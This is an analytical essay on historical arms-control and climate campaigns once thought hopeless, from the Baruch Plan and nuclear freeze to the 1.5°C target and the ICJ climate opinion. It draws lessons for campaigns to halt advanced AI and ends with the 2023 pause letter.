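People who campaign for a worldwide halt to AI often look to arms control for precedents, because both require rival states to give up something each fears the others will keep. Since 1945 campaigners have asked governments to put atomic energy under international control, to freeze nuclear arsenals, and to ban landmines, nuclear weapons and autonomous weapons. Many well-informed people thought these demands hopeless. They were usually right that the demands would not be met, but it is harder to say what else the campaigns achieved, partly because campaigners and their opponents wrote much of the history.

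### The Baruch Plan

In 1944, while American scientists were still building the first atomic bomb, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged President Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about it and begin talks on joint control. Bohr left the meeting thinking he had made an impact. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, report that his main effect was to make Roosevelt suspect him of being a security risk. Yet less than two years later, international control was official American policy.

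A group of consultants that included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer drafted the original plan in March 1946. Under it, a UN agency would own the world's nuclear raw materials and run every facility that could serve a weapons programme. The agency would spread its plants among several countries so that no country would gain too much if the scheme collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs last. Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan to the UN, made it harsher. In his version, no country could veto the punishment of a violator, and the first step would be a survey of Soviet resources. The Soviet Union replied that states should destroy all atomic bombs, which only the Americans had, within three months of a treaty taking effect.

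Much of the public took the 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy seriously, and its drafters believed it could work. But by the middle of that year the Truman administration had given up whatever hope it had, and both governments went on negotiating for propaganda. Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, usually said the Soviets would need twenty years to build a bomb, so many officials saw little to lose if the talks failed. In December the plan won ten votes at the UN, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviets tested a bomb in August 1949. The two countries had fewer than 20 bombs between them in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

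One explanation is that the negotiators were at fault. Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Commerce, complained that the Soviets had only two things to bargain with, American ignorance of their research and of their uranium, and that Baruch wanted information about both before deciding whether to continue. Other critics thought Baruch's fight over the veto was pointless, because if a country broke the treaty the others could go to war whatever the UN decided.

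Zaidi and Dafoe accept much of this criticism but call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have exposed Soviet facilities to spying or attack. Stalin had already committed himself to building a bomb, and Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan could have succeeded only if history had gone very differently, for example if Stalin had died in 1945. They admit that the Soviet evidence is thinner than the American, but it mostly supports their view.

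*Cold War to Code War*, by the AI-risk campaign group ControlAI, draws the lesson that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when doing so would be best for humanity. That is only part of the explanation, because even two governments that wanted a deal would have struggled to find an order of steps that left neither exposed along the way.

The failure seems to have done little harm. Both bomb programmes continued unhindered during the talks. American diplomacy did offend Britain and France, and some hawks later used the rejected plan. In 1949 the military analyst George Fielding Eliot proposed giving the Soviets an ultimatum to accept it or face atomic attack on their nuclear facilities. No government adopted his proposal, and people who wanted a preventive war had other arguments for one.

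In 1946 American atomic scientists put more effort into keeping the domestic nuclear programme out of military hands than into studying plans for international control. Zaidi and Dafoe count this as a loss for international control. But if international control was going to fail anyway, the scientists chose well, because in August 1946 Congress put atomic energy under a civilian commission.

The Baruch Plan may also have influenced later arms control. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats the International Atomic Energy Agency as the plan's sequel, describing it as a much weaker body that used partial measures to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. It is hard to tell how much the agency owed to the plan, because governments founded it in 1957, eight years after the first Soviet nuclear test, and partly to promote civilian nuclear power.

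### The Nuclear Freeze

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, started a campaign for a US-Soviet agreement to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The campaign, known as the Freeze, won support from churches, unions and most of the public. On 12 June 1982 as many as a million people rallied for disarmament in New York, then the largest political demonstration in American history.

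The demand for a nuclear freeze still looked unlikely to succeed. President Reagan had opposed earlier nuclear agreements, and according to the National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze*, his administration considered a freeze at current levels contrary to US security. *The SDI a further challenge for the US anti nuclear movement* describes how the White House created a special interdepartmental group to counter the movement's influence on public opinion. In November 1982 Reagan claimed that "Soviet agents" had instigated the campaign. The House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by two votes in August 1982, then passed a weakened, non-binding one by 278 to 149 in May 1983. The Senate voted a freeze down that autumn. The Democrats included a freeze in their 1984 platform and lost 49 states in that year's presidential election. The US and Soviet governments never agreed on a freeze.

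Wittner, in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, argues that the freeze campaign had secured its objectives by the early 1990s. Many of the things it had asked for did happen. By the end of 1992 the United States had stopped testing nuclear weapons and making new warheads. But the Soviet Union no longer existed by then, which gave Americans a strong reason to stop even without the campaign.

A more modest claim is that the Freeze pushed Reagan into negotiating earlier than he wanted. His administration had hoped to delay new talks until it had modernised its weapons. As the movement grew, The New Leader's *Nuclear Arms Control* predicted that if the White House failed to win over the public, it could be "dragged into strategic arms control talks" much sooner than it preferred. Talks on long-range weapons opened on 29 June 1982, 17 days after the New York rally. The rally cannot have caused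 the talks, because Reagan had announced his proposal in May, but the movement was already large by then.

Some of Reagan's allies also thought the movement was winning. In *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, Wittner quotes the conservative activist Terry Dolan, who complained that the "peace" movement had "co-opted the administration". Dolan had no wish to flatter protesters, but he had a reason to exaggerate because he wanted to push Reagan to the right. Wittner calls the complaint overdrawn but thinks the administration adapted its policy to the public mood.

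Knopf (1998), in *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation*, looked beyond Reagan to American decisions during the Cold War about whether to enter strategic arms talks. Using case studies and a statistical analysis that considered several possible influences together, he found that protest was a significant source of decisions to seek talks. This is better evidence than a single case, but there were few such decisions, and people tend to protest most when US-Soviet relations are worst, which can also give a president reason to talk.

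Congress may have been easier to move. In December 1982 it refused Reagan the money to start making the MX, a large new missile. In *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983) credited the Freeze with stimulating this revolt and wrote that no modern president had previously lost a vote over an important weapons appropriation. They wrote this within weeks of the vote, before Congress released money for the missile in 1983. Congress later capped the force at 50, half of what Reagan had wanted. Many members also objected, separately from the Freeze, that nobody had found a convincing way to protect the missiles from a first strike.

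Sceptics have good reason to doubt that the Freeze produced the treaties that followed. Talks on missiles in Europe began in November 1981, before the Freeze became a mass movement. Even Wittner, in *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, traces the early pressure for talks to West European leaders, who faced large protests in their own countries. The treaty that removed those missiles came in 1987, after the Freeze had faded and Mikhail Gorbachev had taken power. Its terms resembled an offer Reagan had made in 1981. President George H. W. Bush and others credited "peace through strength", the idea that the American build-up had made the Soviets negotiate.

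If Washington and Moscow had agreed to a freeze in 1982, the Soviet Union would have kept hundreds of new missiles aimed at Western Europe, while NATO had not yet deployed its own. Moscow would then have had less reason to scrap them. So the freeze campaign may have helped to start negotiations whose best result depended partly on there being no freeze. The case for the build-up also has a weakness, because the Soviets walked out of the talks when the American missiles arrived in 1983 and made their large concessions only under a new leader.

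Peterson (2011), in *Peace through strength*, observes that historians of Reagan tend to play down the political threat the Freeze posed, while memoirs by former members dominate the movement's own history. He also thinks Wittner gives the movement too much credit for ending the arms race. The evidence best supports an effect on timing and tone. The Freeze probably made the administration more careful about how it discussed nuclear war and brought forward the talks on long-range weapons, though these produced no treaty until 1991.

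### The landmine ban

The International Campaign to Ban Landmines began in 1992, when six organisations joined to demand that states stop using, making, stockpiling and selling anti-personnel mines. These mines explode when a person steps on or near them, often years after a war has ended. Nearly every army had them, and the obvious place to negotiate was the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN-backed treaty whose members decide by consensus. In May 1996 the members agreed to tighten the rules on mines but not to ban them.

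In October 1996 the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised a conference in Ottawa by inviting governments to return in December 1997 to sign a treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, which nobody had yet negotiated. Many diplomats thought this reckless. Fourteen months later, 122 countries signed. The United States had asked for an exception for Korea and stayed out when the others refused. Russia, China, India and Pakistan also stayed out. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines and its coordinator, Jody Williams, won the Nobel Peace Prize.

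The campaigners deserve much of the credit, since they documented the injuries, helped to draft the treaty and persuaded governments that had shown little interest. But they also chose a demand that most signatories could meet without much military risk. The Cold War was over, few of these countries expected an invasion, and the International Committee of the Red Cross had argued in a published study that mines rarely decided battles. Supporters also left a forum where any large power could block them, which avoided the kind of veto that had helped to defeat the Baruch Plan.

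The Mine Ban Treaty achieved a lot. Its members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. Recorded annual casualties from mines and other leftover explosives fell from over 9,000 in 1999 to under 4,000 in 2013. New wars then pushed them up again.

Then Russia invaded Ukraine and laid mines on a huge scale. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, all of which border Russia, moved to leave the mine-ban treaty, and the last withdrawal took effect in early 2026. Ukraine announced that it would suspend its obligations. These governments had joined when they felt safe, and changed their minds when a neighbour outside the treaty made them feel unsafe. More than 150 countries remain members, so the ban has not collapsed. But the withdrawals suggest that the ban depended more on mines being of little value to its members, and less on a general belief that mines are unacceptable,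 than campaigners had hoped.

### The nuclear ban as a test of stigma

The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, which began in 2007, copied the landmine campaign. Its supporters knew that the nuclear powers would refuse to negotiate a ban. They wanted other countries to adopt one, so that nuclear weapons would come to seem as shameful as poison gas. Banks might then stop financing the companies that make them, voters in allied countries might object to hosting them, and the nuclear powers might eventually find them a burden. In July 2017, 122 states voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, and it took effect in January 2021. More than 70 countries have joined, but none of them has nuclear weapons or belongs to NATO.

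Critics who predicted that the nuclear powers would ignore the treaty were therefore right, but campaigners had predicted the same. They defended the treaty because they expected it to change attitudes, whereas Boxill and Hill defend protest even when it changes nothing. If the aim is stigma, evidence that attitudes and behaviour have not changed can count against the strategy.

Members of the nuclear weapons ban treaty held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. According to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026), they adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus. They agreed to set up an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it. Consensus was easier to reach than in the landmine talks of 1996 because the countries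 that would have objected were absent.

Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026) quotes the treaty members' criticism of "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence", the belief that nuclear weapons keep countries safe by making it too dangerous to attack them. In the same declaration, the members expressed alarm that states were relying more on deterrence and modernising their arsenals. If the stigma against nuclear weapons were spreading to the countries that have them, or that rely on an ally's for protection, one would expect the opposite.

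Japan is the only country to have suffered atomic attack, but some people there want to revise its long-standing principles against nuclear weapons, according to Kawasaki's *核兵器の禁止から廃絶へ* ("From banning nuclear weapons to abolishing them", 2026). They expect a new nuclear cruise missile that the United States is developing to come to East Asia, and they want it to be allowed into Japanese territory.

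None of this proves that the strategy has failed. The treaty is less than six years old, and reliance on nuclear weapons might have grown even faster without it, given the war in Ukraine. But defenders could say the same after any bad year. Their case would be stronger if they said in advance what would count as failure, such as no ally of a nuclear power joining by 2035. Helping victims is worthwhile whatever happens to the stigma, so the treaty's value doesn't depend on that test alone.

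Some opponents also feared that the ban would damage the older Non-Proliferation Treaty, to which five nuclear powers belong. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports trouble at that treaty's 2026 review conference. But the 2015 conference ended without agreement two years before the ban existed, so the ban is unlikely to be the main cause. The trouble also makes it doubtful that campaigners would have achieved more by working through the older treaty.

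### The deadline for autonomous weapons

Since 2013 the coalition Stop Killer Robots has campaigned for a treaty on weapons that can choose and attack targets without a human deciding on each attack. UN Secretary-General António Guterres hoped for a legally binding agreement by the end of 2026. The talks took place under the same convention, which requires consensus and had failed to ban landmines. Days before its review conference in November, Travers (2026) asked in the headline of *Regulating 'Killer Robots'* whether the conference would be "another missed opportunity".

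The campaign for legal rules on AI weapons fell short, at least by its own standard. Løvold (2026) recounts in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that the conference began with a clear majority backing a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. On the last night, the proposal's supporters made a series of concessions to win over Russia and the United States. The "protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding provisions". At around two in the morning, the draft still promised to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions", but by half past three both phrases had gone. The final text commits states to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", with no settled legal status, and experts will report back in 2028.

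Løvold, who works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, blames Russia and the United States, and that is largely fair. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and would not accept the word "negotiate". *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. But two EU diplomats said that the UK, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules, so Russia may have spared others from objecting more openly. Armies also see much more value in autonomous weapons than most saw in landmines in 1997. The Pentagon created an Autonomous Warfare Command a month before the conference.

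The deadline helped by making governments state a position. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations, and many others supported them. But the deadline also weakened these countries' bargaining position at the end. A Brazilian diplomat said they softened their demands because they feared leaving with nothing, whereas Russia would have been content with that outcome.

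ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement", though she conceded that people could see it less favorably. Campaigners called it a watered-down mandate. Activists say that in a few places armies have already used drones that can strike on their own, and that each year of talks makes the weapons harder to ban.

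Løvold concludes that states serious about rules will have to pursue them elsewhere, as the landmine campaigners did after 1996. If those states left, they could probably write a treaty quickly, but its value would depend on whether it changed what armies do in the countries that stayed out. The nuclear ban is a discouraging precedent.

### The campaigns nobody remembers

These five cases are a poor sample of arms-control campaigns, because people seldom remember the ones that failed quietly. They remember the landmine campaign because it won and the Baruch Plan because an arms race followed. Between 1920 and 1945, for instance, people who feared that bombers would destroy civilisation proposed placing aviation under international control. Zaidi and Dafoe consider this the next best parallel to the attempt to control atomic energy, yet campaigners rarely mention it.

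Suppose campaigners make 100 demands that experts consider hopeless, and four succeed. If historians write about all four successes but only four of the 96 failures, their readers will see a success rate of 50%, when the real rate is 4%. If one of the four would have succeeded without a campaign, because the weapon was obsolete or a war had just ended, then campaigning made the difference in 3% of cases. A reader who assumed it made the difference in 50% would overestimate its effect more than sixteenfold.

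Other distortions are harder to correct with arithmetic. Campaigners who won may remember their early odds as worse than they were, which makes the victory seem more impressive and the next long shot more attractive. Participants also tend to write the histories of their own campaigns, as Peterson found with the Freeze. Some errors instead understate what campaigns achieved, because officials dislike admitting that protesters influenced them, and a failed campaign may have small or slow effects that nobody looks for.

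A better method is to include the times when nothing happened. Knopf's analysis has this advantage, because it asks whether presidents sought talks more often when protest was strong than when it was weak, and does not start from famous successes. For a single case, Zaidi and Dafoe advise against relying on the outcome, since one large shock could have changed it. They look instead at how officials formed beliefs and made decisions along the way. (Climate campaigns raise the same problem; see *What became of climate campaigns that were thought hopeless?*)

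### What the cases can support

No one can derive a success rate from these cases, so a campaigner cannot use them to judge whether a worldwide halt to AI has a 1% or a 10% chance. They do show that a government can endorse a goal quickly without being prepared to do what it requires. The United States adopted international control of atomic energy as policy within two years of Bohr's memorandum, and the shock of Hiroshima helped. But many of the officials who adopted the policy would not have accepted the risks that a deal required. Campaigners who win a government's support for a halt should therefore ask what that government would give up to get one, and in what order.

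The cases also suggest that a campaign's success depends partly on how much states value the weapon they are asked to give up. Mines had little value to most of the countries that signed the landmine ban in 1997, and the five that left did so when mines became more valuable to them. Governments and companies expect enormous gains from advanced AI, so in this respect a halt looks more like the Baruch Plan than the landmine ban.

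A coalition of willing countries is also less useful against AI than against mines. Each country that gives up mines makes its own fields safer, even if Russia keeps laying them elsewhere. But a ban on superintelligence, as Yudkowsky argues, has to be effective everywhere. A treaty among countries that are not building it might still help shape opinion or give governments a text to adopt later, but the nuclear ban has not yet been shown to change the behaviour of nuclear-armed states.

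Zaidi and Dafoe warn that AI differs from nuclear weapons in ways that could make it either harder or easier to control. Private companies develop most AI, its dangers are harder to picture than a destroyed city, and inspectors would find it harder to track. But today's great powers know far more about one another than Truman and Stalin did, and their interests conflict less sharply. These differences are reason enough not to assume that AI controls would fail as the attempt to control nuclear weapons did in 1946.

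## What became of climate campaigns that were thought hopeless?

Most armies could give up landmines with little disruption, but fossil fuels supply about 80% of the energy Americans use. Campaigners against fossil fuels have heard for decades that their demands are unrealistic. Governments have not met the largest demands, but several campaigns have got further than most observers expected.

### The limit that small islands wanted

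In 1996 the European Union adopted a goal of limiting global warming to 2°C above the pre-industrial temperature. Other governments gradually followed, and 2°C became the usual line between tolerable and dangerous warming. Webster's *A brief history of the 1.5C target* recounts how the Alliance of Small Island States, a group of countries that negotiate together, asked German scientists in 2008 what 2°C of warming would do. The answer convinced Tuvalu's negotiators that anything above 2°C would be disastrous for their country, and they began to press for a much stricter limit.

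At the Copenhagen climate conference in 2009, Tuvalu and other island and African states called for a limit of 1.5°C. Many people thought this was unrealistic, and some blamed Tuvalu for dividing developing countries, since China and India did not support it. By one account, Chinese delegates tried to remove the 1.5°C limit from the text in the final hours, and President Mohamed Nasheed of the Maldives asked, "How can you ask my country to go extinct?" The Copenhagen Accord adopted 2°C and committed countries only to considering 1.5°C.

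That promise gave the islands another chance to argue for 1.5°C. In 2010 governments agreed to review the 2°C goal in the light of new science, and in 2015 a UN report based on the views of 70 scientists found it inadequate as a safe limit. By the Paris conference that December, 106 countries supported 1.5°C. The Paris Agreement commits governments to hold warming "well below" 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. Benjamin and Thomas (2019), in *1.5 To Stay Alive*, write that the figure surprised many observers, although the islands had fought for it for years.

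The goal was also fairly easy to concede, because "pursue efforts" does not oblige any country to cut its emissions by a particular amount. According to the Wilson Center's *Small Island States and the Paris Agreement*, the rest of the text did not support the goal.

The clearest early effect was on research. In Paris, governments asked the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, for a special report on 1.5°C. Climate Analytics (2018), a research institute that advises island states, gives the islands' campaign much of the credit for the report. The IPCC found that carbon dioxide emissions would have to reach net zero by about 2050 to limit warming to 1.5°C, compared with about 2070 for 2°C. Many governments then adopted 2050 as their target. Few have policies that would meet it, but without the campaign they might well have chosen a later date.

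2024 was the first calendar year to average more than 1.5°C above the pre-industrial level. The Paris limit refers to an average over decades, so one hot year did not break it, but few scientists now expect the world to stay within it. According to Germanwatch's *What does exceeding the 1.5°C limit mean* (2026), at least a temporary breach is inevitable, probably by the early 2030s, and warming will very likely pass 1.7°C too. Staying below 1.7°C would require cutting global emissions by 5% a year, or about 40% in a decade, and nobody yet knows whether they have peaked.

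### Did the target help or mislead?

Oliver Geden, an IPCC author at the German research institute SWP, accepted that 1.5°C was physically possible. "It just contradicts everything we know about how the world works," he said in Grist's *The world's most ambitious climate goal is essentially out of reach*. Grist also described how modellers, at policymakers' request, kept the target attainable on paper by assuming that people would remove carbon dioxide from the air. The Economist's *The world is going to miss the totemic 1.5°C climate target* acknowledged real progress since Paris but called the British government's 2021 claim to have kept the target alive misleading. Legal Planet's *The IPCC should just say 1.5 C is dead* (2023) argued for admitting failure and aiming to stay as far below 2°C as possible. False hope could do practical harm, because a city that builds its sea walls for 1.5°C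 will be badly protected at 2°C.

Rogelj (2024), in *Ambitious global warming target still feasible and necessary*, defends the 1.5°C target even if the world overshoots it, because every fraction of a degree matters and governments should bring warming back down to it as quickly as possible. The Irish Times' *Overshooting 1.5 degrees* (2025) reports the fear that a looser goal would mean accepting the loss of coral reefs and ice sheets. Returning to 1.5°C would be hard, though. According to SWP's *Overshoot*, the world would have to remove more carbon dioxide than it emits for a sustained period, and even that would not undo all the harm.

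In autumn 2025, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that "we must admit our failure", the journalist von Eichhorn reported. But in May 2026 he said that the goal was still within reach, according to UN Geneva's *General Assembly backs historic World Court climate crisis ruling* (2026).

The two sides disagree mainly about what a target is for. The 1.5°C target is wrong as a forecast, and politicians who present it as one mislead people. It can still be useful as a standard for judging what governments do, even while they are missing it, and the best evidence of this came from a court. The critics of 2009 were right that governments would not cut emissions fast enough, but they underestimated what the islands could achieve by getting the target into a treaty.

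### The students who went to the World Court

In 2019, 27 students at the University of the South Pacific formed a group to persuade Pacific leaders to take climate change to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's highest court. Palau had announced a similar plan in 2011 and dropped it. The students wanted an advisory opinion, which is not binding. Only UN bodies can request one, so the students needed the support of most of the world's governments. Dunne, Gabbatiss and Lempriere (2025), in *ICJ*, describe how Vanuatu took up the cause in 2021, won over all 18 members of the Pacific Islands Forum and gathered 105 sponsors. The UN General Assembly unanimously requested the opinion in March 2023.

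Large emitters, including the United States, China and the UK, argued that states' climate duties are only those in the climate treaties. On 23 July 2025 the judges unanimously rejected this. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23 July 2025* (2025) sets out their main findings:

- 1.5°C is the primary agreed temperature goal under the Paris Agreement.
- National climate plans must be as ambitious as possible and must together be capable of achieving that goal, so governments cannot put whatever they like in them.
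- States have duties under general international law to protect the climate, even if they have left the climate treaties.
- A state that fails to act on emissions, for example by licensing or subsidising fossil fuels, may be committing a wrongful act and may owe compensation.

The judges did not rule that any particular country had broken the law. They accepted that tracing harm to one state's emissions is harder than tracing it to local pollution, though not impossible, and left the question to be decided case by case.

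Governments had agreed unanimously to ask for the court's opinion on climate obligations. In May 2026 the General Assembly voted 141 to 8, with 28 abstentions, to back it, according to the Irish Examiner's *UN backs historic climate crisis ruling, despite US attempts to stop resolution*. The United States voted against, and Inside Climate News' *U.N. General Assembly Embraces Court Opinion* reports that it had pressed other countries to demand that Vanuatu withdraw the resolution. Vanuatu kept the resolution but changed the text, and The Jordan Times' *UN members reinforce nations' climate change obligations* (2026) attributes the milder tone to pressure from major emitters.

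In six years the students got what they had campaigned for, but the opinion does not force any country to emit less. Its value depends on whether judges and negotiators use it. A lawyer who challenges a weak national climate plan can now cite the Court's reading of the Paris Agreement, and that reading relies on the figure that Tuvalu failed to get adopted in 2009.

### The bill that failed and the law that passed

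Campaigners in the United States expected Congress to pass a climate bill that failed in the Senate. The bill would have capped the country's carbon emissions and let companies trade emission permits, a system known as cap and trade. Both main candidates for president in 2008 had supported versions of cap and trade. The House passed the bill by 219 votes to 212 in June 2009. In July 2010 the Senate's Democratic leader, Harry Reid, gave up on it because no version could get the 60 votes needed to end debate.

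The political scientist Skocpol (2013), in *Naming the Problem*, blames the campaign's failure on its strategy. Its leaders, an alliance of large companies and environmental groups called the US Climate Action Partnership, negotiated a detailed bargain among themselves and expected Congress to adopt it. They counted on Republicans such as Senator John McCain, who withdrew their support. Opponents organised voters, and conservative Tea Party protesters confronted members of Congress in their home districts. Skocpol contrasts the climate campaign with the one for health reform, which built a national network of local groups and succeeded in the same Congress. She also thinks the failed attempt left climate campaigners worse off, because it mobilised fierce opponents.

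The comparison is helpful but covers only two campaigns. Every Senate Democrat voted for health reform in December 2009, whereas Democrats from coal and oil states split from the rest of the party over the climate bill, so better organising might not have saved it. Legal Planet's *The Death of Climate Legislation Revisited* (2013) adds that failure is the default outcome for any bill in the American system.

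Twelve years later Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act, which included about $379 billion for climate and energy, mostly as tax credits and grants. In July 2022 the bill had seemed "all but dead" (Green 2022, *How did the Democrats' major spending bill get off life support*), because Democrats needed all 50 of their senators and Joe Manchin of West Virginia had refused to support it. Manchin and Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, then revived it in secret talks. Analysts expected US emissions to fall to about 40% below 2005 levels by 2030, including cuts that were already likely.

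Senators who worked on the law say that the earlier failure taught them what to avoid. *How Senate Dems broke decadeslong climate losing streak*, a news report from Sen. Brian Schatz's office, quotes Schatz on the aim of building "a winning coalition, not just a winning message or winning bill". The new law contained almost no penalties for burning fossil fuels. The sociologist Driscoll (2025) explains in *Laying Green Groundwork* that this mattered because senators from both parties had feared that a carbon price would raise their constituents' energy bills. Driscoll adds that most countries that now have a carbon price subsidised clean energy first.

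However, the Senate's rules may have shaped the law as much as any lesson from 2010. Democrats could avoid the 60-vote requirement only with a budget bill, which could not contain ordinary regulations. Clean energy had also become a large industry by the time the law passed, including in Republican states. The 2009 campaign probably helped Democrats choose a better bill but also strengthened the opposition, and the country had no comprehensive climate law in the meantime.

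Environmental groups credit public pressure for the 2022 climate law. According to the Sierra Club's *How a Climate Bill Became Law*, there would have been no political will to act without grassroots organising. Senator Ed Markey, a co-author of the 2009 bill, also credited young voters. They have a good case that public pressure put climate change on the agenda and gave Democrats a reason to write a bill. Activists occupied Nancy Pelosi's office in 2018 to demand a Green New Deal, and by 2020 climate change was a leading issue in a presidential campaign for the first time. But pressure from climate activists does not explain Manchin's deciding vote. Insider bargaining settled what was in the bill and whether it passed. Manchin removed a $150 billion programme to clean up electricity generation, demanded new oil and gas leases, and accepted tax credits that he and Senator Ron Wyden had been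 discussing for ten years.

In the summer of 2025, President Trump and a Republican Congress repealed the Inflation Reduction Act's long-term tax credits for wind and solar power and its $7,500 credit for buying an electric car. Many Democrats had expected the law's benefits to make repeal too unpopular. Oxford Smith School's *Who will oppose a repeal of the Inflation Reduction Act* (2025) had calculated that Republican districts received more than three-quarters of the related private investment, and called this potentially decisive.

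One reason may be that voters did not connect the factories with the law. For *Why Biden-era clean energy investment policies had limited political returns*, Gazmararian, Jensen and Tingley (2026) surveyed 5,000 people in 2024. Those who lived near new projects were more likely to notice them but no more likely to credit the Biden administration, and the public thought governors were most responsible. In Heatmap's *Transcript*, Gazmararian recalls asking a local politician in Weirton, West Virginia, who was behind the town's new battery plant. The politician laughed and named the governor's dog, which attended ribbon-cuttings. Gazmararian thinks more speeches from Washington would have done little without unions and civic groups to explain the policy locally, a view similar to Skocpol's 2010 diagnosis.

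Some of the Inflation Reduction Act's effects will outlast its tax credits. Citizens' Climate Lobby's *What we achieved by passing and protecting the IRA* uses Princeton forecasts to estimate that the United States will still emit about a billion tons less carbon dioxide than if the Act had never passed. That is about a fifth of the country's annual emissions.

### A treaty without the main producers

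The Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative campaigns for an agreement to phase out coal, oil and gas production, whereas UN talks have mostly covered emissions. In April 2026, 57 countries took part in the first intergovernmental conference on moving away from fossil fuels, which Colombia and the Netherlands hosted in Santa Marta, Colombia. Tzeporah Berman, who founded the campaign, told reporters that in 30 years of climate talks countries had never before met to discuss a phase-out (Newsday, 2026).

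The conference did not negotiate a treaty or any other political agreement, as Amnesty International's *Santa Marta conference* (2026) acknowledges, but the organisers have announced a second conference for 2027. The campaign describes the official report on the first, published in June, as the strongest support yet for its proposal. The campaign's main evidence is that 80% of the sectors that took part wanted an international mechanism for the phase-out. Most of these were interest groups, not governments, although the Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative's *Santa Marta Conference* (2026) says that many governments mentioned the idea too. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026) describes the meeting as a complement to the UN talks and says some participants hope it will lead to treaty negotiations.

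Like the landmine campaigners, these countries have left a forum where others could block them. But they account for only about 20% of global energy supply, according to Mongabay's *Santa Marta report by 57 nations defines rapid fossil fuel transition path* (2026). Suppose that countries with a fifth of the world's fossil fuel production cut it by half. World supply would fall by 10%, or by only 5% if other producers replaced half of the missing fuel. Even a 5% cut would be more than most climate policies achieve. The 57 countries also account for about 30% of energy demand, so they could limit the replacement by buying less. It is too early to tell whether any of them will.

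### What partial success was worth

These are campaigns that people remember, so we can't use them to estimate how often such campaigns succeed, but we can see what a campaign leaves behind when it gets only part of what it wanted. The islands' campaign is the best example. The world will probably pass 1.5°C, but the campaign led to research that changed governments' target dates and to a standard that the ICJ then adopted. The 2022 Act has already led to some factories and lower emissions. The 2009 bill left mainly lessons, which Democrats might have learned more easily, and the Santa Marta conference has so far produced little beyond plans for further meetings.

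How long a gain lasted depended partly on how easily opponents could undo it. One party with a narrow majority could repeal a tax credit, but nobody can repeal a scientific finding, and the United States could not prevent the General Assembly from endorsing the Court's opinion. Governments can still ignore the finding and the opinion, however, and the gains that lasted longest were also the ones that required the least from governments at the time.

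### Why partial success may mean less for AI

Climate campaigners can value a partial success because warming rises roughly in proportion to total carbon dioxide emissions. By the IPCC's best estimate, every 1,000 billion tonnes warms the planet by about 0.45°C. The billion tons saved by the 2022 Act will therefore prevent only about 0.0005°C of warming, but the next billion tons saved will prevent as much again, whatever other countries do.

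Some people who want a halt to advanced AI, including Yudkowsky, believe that nothing similar is true of superintelligence and that a ban with gaps would only delay the catastrophe.

The value of partial success depends on how likely each project is to end in disaster. Suppose ten projects are trying to build superintelligence and each has an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Stopping five of the projects would reduce it to about 41%. But if each project had a 99% chance of causing a catastrophe, stopping nine of the ten would reduce the total only from almost 100% to 99%. The projects may also share the same mistakes, in which case stopping half of them would help less than the first calculation suggests. Campaigners who think anything short of a halt fails are therefore assuming that nearly every attempt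 would cause a catastrophe. Someone who thinks the danger is smaller has good reason to welcome partial measures.

Climate change also has thresholds. An ice sheet that has begun to collapse may not recover, and a slightly smaller rise in sea level doesn't help an island that is already underwater. In *Beyond baby steps*, a reply to Skocpol in Grist, a climate campaigner argued that partial measures had helped in health reform but might not help with a problem that has a deadline. But governments that miss 1.5°C can still try for 1.6°C, while people who lost control of a superintelligence might not get another chance.

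## What have campaigns to halt advanced AI achieved so far?

No government has adopted a halt to advanced AI. Campaigners have called for one in open letters since 2023, in street protests, and, since September 2026, through a bill before Congress. Over the same period, three US states passed much milder laws. The discussion has changed a lot and the law only a little, and campaigns are only one possible cause of either change.

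### Two open letters

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking every AI company to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier. The letter called on governments to "step in and institute a moratorium" if the companies refused. Sanders recalls in *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear* that more than 1,000 experts signed it, including Elon Musk.

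Few people expected the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter to bring about a pause in AI development. The AI researcher Andrew Ng said that only governments could stop every team, and that they shouldn't. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told the Guardian six months after the letter that he had not expected companies to stop. None did, and in July 2023 Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced a new AI company, xAI.

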